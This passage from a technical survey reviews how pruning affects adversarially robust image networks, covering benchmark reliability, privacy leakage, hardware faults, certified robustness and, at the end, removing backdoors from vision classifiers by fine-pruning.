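### How far the ranking can be trusted

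The benchmark reports one result for each network, without error bars. At 90% sparsity on ResNet18, RADMM, HYDRA, Robust Bird and TwinRep are within 0.8 points of each other. *S2AP* measured a standard deviation of 1.3 points for HYDRA at this sparsity, so the benchmark gives little evidence for ranking these four.

A different training set-up can matter even more. *S2AP*, which shares its first author with the survey, also tests HARP and HYDRA on ResNet18 with AutoAttack at 8/255, but reports quite different results. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

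| Method and source | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, benchmark | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| HARP, S2AP paper | 49.47 | 48.29 | 42.24 |
| HYDRA, benchmark | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| HYDRA, S2AP paper | 46.76 | 42.95 | 36.10 |

In the benchmark, HARP loses four points of robust accuracy by 90% sparsity and nothing more up to 99%. In the later paper, it loses nothing at 90% and seven points at 99%. The difference presumably comes from some detail of the pruning or fine-tuning, because the unpruned networks had almost the same robust accuracy (49.48% and 49.36%). Random variation doesn't explain it either, since HARP's standard deviations in the later paper are below half a point. With the later figures, HARP would beat Flying Bird at 90% and 95% sparsity and be level with it at 99%.

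MAD and RST may also be better than the benchmark shows, because Piras et al. could not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results for either method. Their results were about five points too low for MAD and about 15 points too low for RST, which searches for robust masks over random weights. In the benchmark, RST reached 14.3% on ResNet18 and 27.0% on VGG16 at 90% sparsity. *S2AP* reports almost the reverse, with 34.4% on ResNet18 and 13.2% on VGG16. Because these results differ so much, neither paper gives a reliable estimate of how well RST works.

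Most of the 26 methods were not retested because they had no usable public code. Two had code, but Piras et al. could not fix its bugs or extend it to the chosen networks. They invited researchers to submit new methods to a public leaderboard, and asked the developers of the retested methods to send better networks if they thought the results were unfair.

### Compared with the best unpruned networks

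The differences between good pruning methods are small compared with the gains from larger networks and more training data. In May 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench's public collection, which Croce and colleagues maintain, was a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than that of the best pruned ResNet18 in the benchmark. On ImageNet, the best network in the February 2026 version of the list was a large vision transformer with 59.7% robust accuracy at 4/255.

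These networks are far bigger than ResNet-18, so they are not direct alternatives for a small device. But the collection also contains small networks that are more robust than the ones in the pruning benchmark. An unpruned ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 55.5%, and a close variant trained partly on artificially generated images has 58.5%. The network that HARP started from had 49.5% before pruning. Pruning one of the stronger small networks might raise the final robustness by more than switching between good pruning methods, although the benchmark didn't test this.

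RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 from the HYDRA paper with 57.1% robust accuracy, but doesn't state its sparsity. A ResNet18 that Piras et al. pruned to 90% sparsity with HYDRA, but without additional training images, has 43.3% robust accuracy.

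## What else is lost when a robust network is pruned?

Average accuracy leaves out several effects of pruning. Two networks with the same clean and robust accuracy may fail on different images, run at different speeds, or reveal different amounts about their training data.

### Which images suffer

In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) compared pruned networks with their dense originals image by image. They pruned two CIFAR-10 networks to 90% and 95% sparsity with each of three methods (ATMC, RADMM and HYDRA), which gave 12 pruned networks.

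They first attacked these networks with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. For 11 of the 12, robust accuracy was 1.2 to 7.1 points lower than the paper or its code had reported. For all six original networks, the overestimate was larger at 95% sparsity than at 90%. A single result on 1,000 images is uncertain by about 1.6 points, but the consistent direction suggests that weak attacks miss more of the damage as sparsity rises.

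They then sorted all 10,000 test images by whether the dense and the pruned network each classified them correctly without an attack. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all images.

| Method, network and sparsity | Both right | Only dense right | Only pruned right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34, 90% | 82.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.5 |
| RADMM, ResNet18, 90% | 75.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 15.5 |
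| RADMM, VGG16, 95% | 68.9 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 21.2 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4, 90% | 82.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 13.1 |

Pruning ResNet18 to 90% sparsity with RADMM raises its clean accuracy by 1.3 points. But the pruned network misclassifies 371 images that the dense network classified correctly, which the average accuracy does not show.

To see what these images had in common, Piras and colleagues ran a minimum-norm attack on the dense network to measure how far each image lies from the decision boundary. Across the 12 networks, when an image that pruning lost was paired with one that both networks got right, the lost image was closer to the boundary in 89% to 96% of pairs. Distance predicted less reliably which of the dense network's errors pruning would correct. When a corrected image was paired with one that stayed wrong, the corrected image was closer in 64% to 80% of pairs.

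A small shift in the boundary can only affect images near it, so the direction of this result is unsurprising. The result is useful because a developer can measure the distances before pruning and predict which images are at risk. Piras and colleagues suggest weighting training images by their distance from the boundary, but they didn't try it. They also grouped images by the predictions for unaltered versions, so the groups don't show which images become vulnerable to attack. An image that newly fails at 8/255 must have withstood attack at that budget in the dense network, so it started further from the boundary.

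Losses may also differ between classes. Piras and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning reduced accuracy most on rare and atypical images and on the smallest groups in unbalanced datasets. That work linked the uneven losses partly to distance from the boundary, so pruning a robust network could also reduce accuracy more for classes with many images near the boundary. *Samples on Thin Ice* can't confirm this, because it used a dataset with classes of equal size and didn't report results by class.

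### Pruned networks and small dense ones

A developer who needs a small robust network could train one adversarially from the start instead of pruning a larger one. Ye and colleagues compared the two approaches using networks whose layer sizes scale with a width w. Their ResNet is a full ResNet18 at w = 16 and has a sixteenth of the filters in each layer at w = 1. They used RADMM to remove whole filters from wide networks, so the pruned network had the same structure as the small one trained from scratch.

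The table shows clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Width | Trained from scratch | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.2 / 38.0 |
| 2 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 71.8 / 42.9 |
| 4 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.9 / 47.2 |
| 8 | 77.3 / 47.3 | 81.8 / 48.0 |

The pruned network is better at every width, but its lead in robust accuracy ranges from only 0.4 to 3.6 points.

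On MNIST, the difference was much larger. Networks of width 1 and 2 failed to learn when Ye and colleagues trained them adversarially from scratch. Their accuracy was 11.35% with or without an attack, the same as always answering with the most common digit. Networks pruned from width 8 to the same two sizes had robust accuracies of 92.2% and 93.9%. Ye and colleagues also tried seven ways of setting the starting weights at width 1, with ten runs each. Only two ever succeeded, and the resulting networks were much less accurate than the pruned ones.

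This helps to explain why robust training fails in small networks. Pruning found robust weights for a network of width 1, so on MNIST, at least, the network had enough capacity, but ordinary adversarial training usually doesn't find such weights. The larger network must train successfully, though, and pruning from width 2 to width 1 also failed. A larger starting network wasn't always better. At width 1, the network pruned from width 16 had a robust accuracy of 87.8%, over four points lower than the one pruned from width 8.

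The smaller advantage on CIFAR-10 is less certain because it was measured with PGD. When Piras and colleagues retested RADMM with AutoAttack, robust accuracy on one VGG16 fell by 5.8 points, more than any gain in the table. They didn't test small dense networks, so the advantage could be larger or smaller under AutoAttack. Flying Bird also beat small dense networks in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, but it removed individual weights, and that comparison also used PGD.

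### What pruning saves in practice

Suppose a layer has 64 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights for each of 64 input channels, or 36,864 weights in total. Applying them at every position of a 32 × 32 image takes about 37.7 million multiplications. If pruning sets half of the weights to zero at scattered positions, ordinary software still does all 37.7 million multiplications, many of them by zero.

Removing half of the filters leaves a layer that needs 18.9 million multiplications. If the previous layer has also lost half of its filters, this layer has half as many input channels and needs only 9.4 million. *CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) removes whole channels because this reduces both memory and computation.

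Single-weight pruning can still save storage, but the saving is smaller than the share of weights removed, because the file must also record where the remaining weights belong. With 32-bit weights and a mask of one bit per position, a network at 90% sparsity takes up about 13% of its original space. At 99% sparsity it takes up about 4%, which makes it about 24 times smaller rather than 100 times.

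Ye and colleagues also tried column pruning, which removes the weights at the same position in every filter in a layer. It preserved robust accuracy better than removing whole filters did, but not as well as removing single weights.

Pruning after training doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. To obtain the ResNet of width 1 by pruning, Ye and colleagues had to train a network with roughly 250 times as many weights. The pruned network then needs less computation for each prediction, which matters most if it will run on many devices or for a long time.

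### Revealing what was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a network's training data. If a hospital trained a network only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because networks tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. Researchers usually test it on equal numbers of members (records from the training data) and non-members, so random guessing gives an attack accuracy of 50%.

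Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Against Membership Inference Attack*, proposed pruning as a protection. They measure the gain of the best possible attacker as

−log 4 + 2 · JS(p, p′)

where p and p′ are the distributions of the network's outputs for members and non-members. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical, and the attacker can then only guess. Wang and colleagues expected pruning to bring the distributions closer together by reducing overfitting, but they offered this as an intuition and didn't prove it.

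One method prunes a network to several sparsities and keeps the version that gives the attacker the smallest gain. On MNIST, attack accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.4%. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it fell from 69.9% to 63.5%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. The compact network MobileNetV2 did worse on CIFAR-100, where attack accuracy fell by 3.5 points and clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

Later studies found the opposite effect. Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, attacked 255 pruned networks on seven datasets and found that pruning usually increased the leak when clean accuracy stayed about the same. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks*, reported that pruning in several rounds leaks more than pruning once. Differences in the settings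 may explain the conflict.

| | Wang and colleagues | Yuan and Zhang | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | ADMM | One round, four rules | Five rounds |
| Sparsity | Chosen to minimise the leak | 50% to 90% | 50% to 70% |
| Compared with | Plain training | Training with early stopping and a weight penalty | Pruning in one round |
| Main attack | A trained classifier | Nine attacks, one of them new | Ten attacks adapted to the defence |
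| Effect on the leak | Lower | Usually higher | Higher |

Early stopping and weight penalties already reduce overfitting, so a network trained with them has less to gain from pruning. Fine-tuning then exposes it to the same training data again. Wang and colleagues also chose the sparsity for privacy, whereas developers normally choose it for size and accuracy. Their result shows that pruning can reduce privacy leakage, but not that ordinary pruning does.

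Yuan and Zhang trace the leak mainly to the confidence gap, the difference between the network's average confidence in the correct class on members and on non-members. Pruning usually widened this gap, by different amounts for different classes. It also widened the gap in sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a little random noise is added to the input. Their new attack, SAMIA, combines confidence, sensitivity and class, and it remained effective when the attacker didn't know the network's sparsity.

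The amount of leakage also depended on the pruning rule. Removing single weights led to some of the most leakage, while removing the filters with the smallest absolute weights led to the least. Yuan and Zhang think that removing whole filters limits how closely the network can fit the training data during fine-tuning.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Their main graphs compare SAMIA on pruned networks with an older attack on the original networks, so some of the difference may come from the better attack rather than from pruning. They also ran each experiment only once.

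### A defence for networks pruned in rounds

Shang and colleagues blame the additional leak on repeated fine-tuning. To reach 60% sparsity in five rounds, each round removes about 17% of the remaining weights and then trains on the same data again. Some records are also easier to memorise than others. They measure this with a memorisation score:

probability of a correct prediction after training with the record − probability after training without it

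An unusual image might have probabilities of 95% and 30%, which gives a score of 0.65. Retraining a network without each record in turn would take far too long, so Shang and colleagues split the training data into four or five parts and train one network on each. For each record, they compare the network trained on it with the average of the others.

Their defence, WeMem, uses the scores in two ways:

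- A sliding window limits fine-tuning to part of each class in each pass through the data. The window moves along a list sorted by memorisation score, so the network sees each record less often.
- A much stronger weight penalty applies when the network trains on records with high scores.

The table shows results for the window alone and for the window combined with the penalty. The attack is LiRA, which trains other networks with and without a record and checks which group the target network resembles. The leak is the share of members that LiRA identifies when it wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members, so guessing would identify 1%. Each cell gives clean accuracy and leak in percent.

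| Network and data | No WeMem | Window | Window and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 90.5 / 14.0 | 85.8 / 2.3 | 80.4 / 1.2 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 63.9 / 51.4 | 59.1 / 16.0 | 53.1 / 2.7 |
| Small network, location records | 65.1 / 48.3 | 64.3 / 20.0 | 62.4 / 6.9 |

The window column uses lists sorted from low to high scores and the last column uses lists sorted from high to low, because each version generally worked better with that order. The attacker knew about WeMem and applied it to the other networks too, so the test is demanding. Shang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as insignificant, but the combined defence lowered accuracy by about ten points on both image datasets. The window alone is a better compromise on the location records, where it more than halved the leak and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It can also save time because each pass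 uses less data. For a DenseNet121 on a larger image dataset, pruning took 463 seconds instead of 1,616.

These privacy experiments used networks without adversarial training, so their results may not apply to robust ones. Robust overfitting could help an attacker, but sparsity can reduce that overfitting, so pruning a robust network might even reduce the privacy leak. Running the same privacy attacks on dense and pruned versions of a robust network would show whether pruning increases or reduces the leak.

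### Hiding sensitive attributes

A network can also reveal private information about the person whose image it is processing. For example, the internal outputs of a network that learns to recognise blond hair may also indicate the person's gender. Magliolo and colleagues try to remove such information with CutClean.

CutClean attaches a small linear classifier, called a privacy head, to each block of layers and trains it to predict the private attribute. At the same time, the network trains on its main task with a penalty on the mutual information between the heads' predictions and the attribute (how much one reveals about the other). CutClean then removes the channels with the smallest average absolute weights and fine-tunes the network with the same penalty. It allows only sparsities at which the last head's accuracy stays below a limit, which is 65% for attributes with two equally common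 values.

On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, CutClean removed 60% of the channels from a network that recognises blond hair. The last privacy head's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 62.7%, and accuracy on hair colour from 91.8% to 90.3%. For heavy make-up, the head's accuracy fell by 15.9 points at 30% sparsity.

Most of the protection seems to come from the training penalty. Before pruning, the penalty reduced the head's accuracy for the blond-hair network to 51.1% on validation images, which is close to guessing. The head's accuracy for the pruned network was 62.7%, measured on a different set of images, which doesn't suggest that removing channels hid anything more. Pruning made the network smaller while keeping the leak below the chosen limit. Linear heads also measure only what a simple attacker could recover, and a more complex classifier might extract more.

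### Hardware faults

Pruned networks often run on small devices whose memory can develop faults. A stuck-at-zero fault permanently sets a weight to zero, which has the same effect as pruning a random weight without retraining the network. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated these faults in a three-layer network for MNIST. They removed up to 80% of the smallest weights, retrained the network, and then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero.

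After adversarial training, the network's clean accuracy began to fall at a lower fault rate than after ordinary training, and the difference became noticeable once about 20% of the weights had failed. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that faults easily disturb a robust network's carefully placed decision boundary, but they didn't test this explanation.

Pruning had no clear effect. The table gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. PGD had a budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

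| Weights pruned | PGD, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 71.1 ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 79.0 ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Moderately pruned networks appear to tolerate faults best, but the results vary too much to establish this. The unpruned network's average under PGD comes from five runs with a standard deviation near 30 points, so it is uncertain by about 13 points. The outcome evidently depends as much on which weights fail as on how many. At 80% faults, every version performed close to chance.

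The study covers only one small network on an easy task, and only faults that set weights to zero. Faults that hold a weight at a high value could do more damage. Dangarikar and Merkel leave those faults, and tests on real hardware, to later work.

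## Does pruning help to prove that a network is robust?

Surviving AutoAttack doesn't rule out that a stronger attack would succeed, but a certificate does. It proves that the predicted class f(x) stays the same for every change within the budget:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has proved robust. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy and can be far below the accuracy under attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, adversarially trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 2/255, it classified 68.6% of images correctly under attack, but their verifier could certify only 1.5%. Pruning can therefore raise certified accuracy either by making a network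 more robust or by making its robustness easier to prove.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation pushes a whole box of possible images through the network at once. Each pixel value becomes a range with centre μ and radius r, which is ε at the input. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image has a certificate.

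Suppose a neuron has three inputs, with weights of 1, −0.5 and a small third value, and the attacker can move each input by 0.1. The table shows the neuron's range before ReLU for two sets of inputs, with and without the third weight.

| Inputs | Third weight | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | pruned | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
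| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | pruned | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

Pruning narrows the range in both cases, but it also moves the centre, and that can help or hurt.

Interval bounds are often much wider than the true range because they treat neurons as if they varied independently. If two neurons both output x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2.

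### Unstable neurons

A ReLU neuron is unstable if its range includes both negative and positive values. In the table, pruning makes the neuron stable for the first set of inputs and unstable for the second. A stable neuron is easy to analyse because it either always outputs zero or always passes its input on unchanged. A complete verifier, which would find the exact answer given enough time, splits the problem into two cases for each unstable neuron, so 20 unstable neurons can produce about a million cases and 40 about a trillion. Verifiers therefore stop at a time limit and enclose the remaining unstable neurons between two straight lines, which loosens the bound.

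Li and colleagues argue that pruning helps in two ways, by narrowing the intervals and by leaving fewer unstable neurons. They also designed a training penalty to encourage stability. For a neuron with range l to u, they measure instability as −l · u. A range from −1 to 1 scores 1, while the equally wide range from −0.1 to 1.9 scores only 0.19. The penalty, NRSLoss, is

−tanh(1 + l · u / γ²)

Here γ is the scale that batch normalisation, a step before each ReLU, applies to the neuron's channel. Li and colleagues treat channels with a large scale as more important, and dividing by γ² weakens the penalty on those channels. Their full method adds this penalty to the training in a lottery-ticket search, which removes the smallest 20% of the remaining convolutional weights in each of 16 rounds.

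If all of a network's neurons were stable, it would be a linear function over the box, and too much stability makes a network a poor classifier. *Linearity Grafting* takes a related approach, replacing the ReLU of unimportant neurons with a linear function instead of deleting those neurons.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a vote. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

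σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this length is 0.32. To cover every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value on a CIFAR-10 image, it must be √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43, which requires a vote of about 96%. The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

This calculation doesn't use the network's internal structure, so pruning can't tighten the bound by simplifying the layers. Pruning helps only if the pruned network classifies noisy images more consistently.

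### Certified accuracy before and after pruning

Li and colleagues tested nine pruning methods on a seven-layer network with 6.7 million weights, the largest that their complete verifier could handle on a 24 GB graphics processor. They used both adversarial training and certified training, which minimises a provable upper limit on the loss over the whole box. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, in percent. The methods in the last two rows remove whole channels.

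| Method | Certified training: clean / certified | Adversarial training: clean / under attack / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 54.1 / 43.0 | 82.4 / 68.6 / 1.5 |
| Smallest weights | 61.0 / 50.1 | 62.2 / 55.4 / 23.5 |
| HYDRA | 60.5 / 48.3 | 60.4 / 55.4 / 23.5 |
| Smallest weights with NRSLoss | 62.2 / 51.2 | 60.7 / 51.0 / 25.0 |
| StructLTH | 57.5 / 44.6 | 55.6 / 48.3 / 14.0 |
| Network Slimming | 59.2 / 47.5 | 56.9 / 49.6 / 26.0 |

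With certified training, pruning improved both measures by up to eight points. Each pruned network trained from the original starting weights for as long as the unpruned one, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. Pruning may help because a dense network has to keep its weights very small to satisfy the loose interval bounds, while a sparse one can use larger weights and fit the images better.

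With adversarial training, certified accuracy rose much more, but accuracy under attack fell. With Network Slimming, for example, certified accuracy rose from 1.5% to 26.0% and accuracy under attack fell from 68.6% to 49.6%. The true robust accuracy therefore lay between 1.5% and 68.6% before pruning and between 26.0% and 49.6% afterwards, so it may have risen or fallen. The verifier spent an average of 279 seconds per image on the unpruned network, close to its limit of 300, and 73 seconds on the pruned one, which suggests that much of the gain in certified accuracy came from easier proofs.

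The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Li and colleagues verified only 200 images, so a certified accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 3.5 points. They also verified the networks from every pruning round and reported the best result, but had only one result for the unpruned network. At 8/255, the gains with certified training were small. In the journal version of their paper, the best method raised certified accuracy from 29.3% to 31.5%, and two of the nine methods lowered it.

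Random variation between training runs can also be large. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation was 0.06 points for clean accuracy but 28.9 points for certified accuracy at a budget of 0.007. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao used ordinary training and 100 images per network, so the variation may be smaller after certified training. Li and colleagues averaged their certified training results over five seeds but ran each adversarial training experiment only once. Their main experiments used a budget of 2/255 on colour images and 0.1 on greyscale images of clothing, and certified accuracy rose with every method on all three datasets. Chance is unlikely to explain that pattern,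 but it could easily change the ranking of the methods.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes pruning to make verification practical for larger networks. In its tests under attack, removing weights increased robustness on MNIST and removing neurons reduced it, but the opposite happened on a dataset of clothing images. In *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Hu, Li and colleagues use pruning when certifying robustness to changes in brightness and contrast.

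### HYDRA's certified results

In 2020, Sehwag and colleagues combined HYDRA's learned scores with three kinds of certificate: CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds; MixTrain, which uses linear bounds on the neurons; and randomised smoothing. The table shows certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with HYDRA first and the smallest-weight rule second.

| Certificate and network | Unpruned | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
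|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, large convolutional | 45.5 | 47.0 / 46.9 | 46.2 / 46.1 | 39.4 / 34.6 |
| MixTrain, large convolutional | 47.7 | 49.6 / 47.1 | 45.3 / 39.3 | 35.3 / 25.8 |
| Smoothing, VGG16 | 61.1 | 60.7 / 59.6 | 59.9 / 56.8 | 54.4 / 44.1 |

At 90% sparsity, HYDRA raised certified accuracy with both methods that propagate bounds through the layers, but slightly lowered it with smoothing. This fits the idea that pruning mainly tightens the bounds, although the networks also differed.

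HYDRA's advantage over the simple rule of removing the smallest weights is in doubt for interval bounds. When Li and colleagues ran HYDRA's released code with CROWN-IBP on photographs of house numbers, the simple rule gave better results at all three sparsities. At 99% sparsity, certified accuracy was 47.5% with the simple rule and 44.1% with HYDRA.

Sehwag and colleagues also used smoothing to search for masks without fine-tuning the weights. Removing half the weights of a normally trained VGG16 gave a certified accuracy of 53.0%. Doing the same to an adversarially trained network gave 63.6%, higher than the 61.1% for the unpruned network trained for smoothing. As in their PGD experiment, the search amounts to robust training of the mask.

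### A theorem about reinforcement learning

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, make the strongest claim for pruning. They study reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy observes the state of its environment, chooses actions and learns from rewards. At each step, their attacker can change the policy's observation by at most ε, but can't change the environment.

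Let V(s) be the total reward that the policy can expect from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) the total under the best possible attack. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor g per step. Pedley and colleagues prove that

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε for every state s

where α = 2 · (1 + g/(1 − g)²) · R, and R is the largest reward possible in one step. The constant c depends on how the policy turns the network's outputs into random actions. L̃ limits how fast those outputs can change. For activation functions such as ReLU, it is the product over all layers of

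min( ‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞) )

The first norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and the second expression combines the largest column and row sums of absolute weights. The proof has three steps:

1. An earlier theorem limits the lost reward to α times the largest change that the attacker can cause in the probabilities of the policy's actions.
2. That change is at most c times the change in the network's outputs, which is at most L̃ · ε.
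3. Setting a weight to zero can't increase either norm, so L̃ and the whole bound can only fall or stay the same.

The theorem covers feedforward networks with fixed weights, but training after pruning can enlarge the remaining weights and raise the bound again. The policy must either choose from a list of actions with softmax probabilities or add Gaussian noise of fixed size to a continuous action. The proof assumes a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the attacker's change, while the experiments limited its ℓ∞ norm, but switching norms only multiplies the bound by a constant.

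### Can pruning still hurt?

The theorem shows that pruning can't raise an upper bound on the damage, but the damage itself can still grow within that bound. In the earlier example of two neurons that partly cancel, pruning changes the output for a positive observation x from 0.1x to x. This lowers L̃ from 1.90 to 1.41, although the output now changes ten times as fast. Suppose the best action is 0.1x and the reward falls in proportion to the distance from it. If we ignore the random noise in the actions, an attacker who shifts the observation from 1 to 1.1 moves the original policy 0.01 away from the best action. The pruned policy is already 0.9 away without an attack, and the same shift moves it another 0.1. Pruning has therefore lowered the ordinary reward and increased the loss under attack, even though the certificate has improved.

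Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose, and that a tighter bound based on the network's sensitivity near each state does not necessarily fall with pruning. With the discount factor of 0.99 from their experiments, α is about 19,800 · R, although no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 · R. The bound is therefore uninformative unless c · L̃ · ε is below about 0.01. A single layer of 64 × 64 weights with an average absolute size of 0.1 contributes a factor of at least 6.4 to L̃, so for ordinary networks the bound is probably uninformative both before and after pruning.

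A smaller gap between V and Ṽ also doesn't guarantee more reward under attack. If every weight is removed from a policy, its actions no longer depend on its observations, so an attacker can't influence it, but it can't perform the task either. Pedley and colleagues account for this in another theorem, which bounds the shortfall under attack by the sum of three terms: the original policy's ordinary shortfall, the performance lost through pruning, and the bound on the attacker's damage. Pruning lowers the third term but may raise the second by more.

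The experiments used three simulated robots and pruned the policies gradually during training, so the theorem doesn't cover the whole process. They measured reward under four attacks. The table shows the reward after removing the smallest weights, as a multiple of the unpruned policy's reward and averaged over five seeds. For each robot, it gives the sparsity with the highest average of ordinary and attacked reward.

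| Robot | Sparsity | No attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

These are substantial gains, and on Hopper they were largest against two of the stronger attacks. But the comparison favours pruning, because it sets the best of many sparsities, chosen after seeing the results, against a single unpruned baseline. The results also give little reason to prefer removing the smallest weights. Removing weights at random, at its own best sparsities, gave a higher average reward under attack than removing the smallest on all three robots (1.33, 1.37 and 1.35), although Pedley and colleagues found it the least reliable rule overall. On Walker2d, a variant of the smallest-weight rule that used a straight-through estimator reached only 0.90 of the unpruned policy's reward even at its best sparsity,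 with or without an attack.

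## How does pruning remove a backdoor from a network?

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually has a trained network from an untrusted source and a few clean inputs, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's chosen class. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes an attacker who controls all of the training and may even set weights by hand. The defender's only advantage is validation data that the attacker has never seen. Later researchers often assume that the defender has just 500 clean images for CIFAR-10, which is 1% of the training set.

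Without the trigger, the defender can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate. Researchers can measure both because they plant the backdoors themselves. Training a new network would avoid the problem, but the defender outsourced the training to avoid that work. Liu and colleagues report that training AlexNet from scratch takes more than six days, while fine-tuning it takes less than an hour.

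### Backdoor neurons

Pruning can remove a backdoor without ruining the network only if some neurons mainly serve the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found such neurons in their street-sign classifier, where images with the trigger activated neurons that clean images barely activated. Liu and colleagues saw the same in networks for face and speech recognition. Their explanation is that the network has more neurons than its task needs, and training on poisoned data makes some of the unused ones respond to the trigger.

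In this research, a neuron in a convolutional network usually means a whole channel, so pruning a neuron removes a filter. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons and about 11 million weights. A mask over neurons therefore has far fewer entries than a mask over weights, so a few hundred images can be enough to learn it.

Some neurons contribute to both the backdoor and normal behaviour, so removing them weakens the backdoor but also reduces clean accuracy. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, estimated how much the loss on clean and on triggered images would rise if each filter of a backdoored ResNet18 were missing. For some filters, both losses would rise. Most backdoor filters also had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to clean images, so the usual rule of removing the smallest weights would tend to leave the backdoor in place.

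### Neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs barely activate. It prunes only the last convolutional layer, because removing neurons from later layers changes the network's behaviour more than removing them from earlier ones.

1. Run the network on clean validation inputs and record the average output of each neuron in the layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy.
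3. Repeat step 2 until clean accuracy falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean inputs.

Liu and colleagues found that pruning proceeded in roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which had no effect. It then removed neurons that only the trigger activated, so the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Finally, it began to remove neurons needed to classify clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell.

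A network with four neurons, A to D, illustrates all three phases. It classifies a sign as a speed-limit sign if B − C − D + 1 is positive, where each letter is that neuron's output, and as a stop sign otherwise. The attacker wants stop signs with the trigger to be classified as speed-limit signs. Neuron A never activates. Neuron B outputs 6 when the trigger is present and 0.1 otherwise. Of ten stop signs, three activate C and the other seven activate D, each with an output of 4. Ten speed-limit signs activate neither C nor D.

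| Neuron removed | Its average output, clean images | Its average output, triggered stop signs | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.1 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
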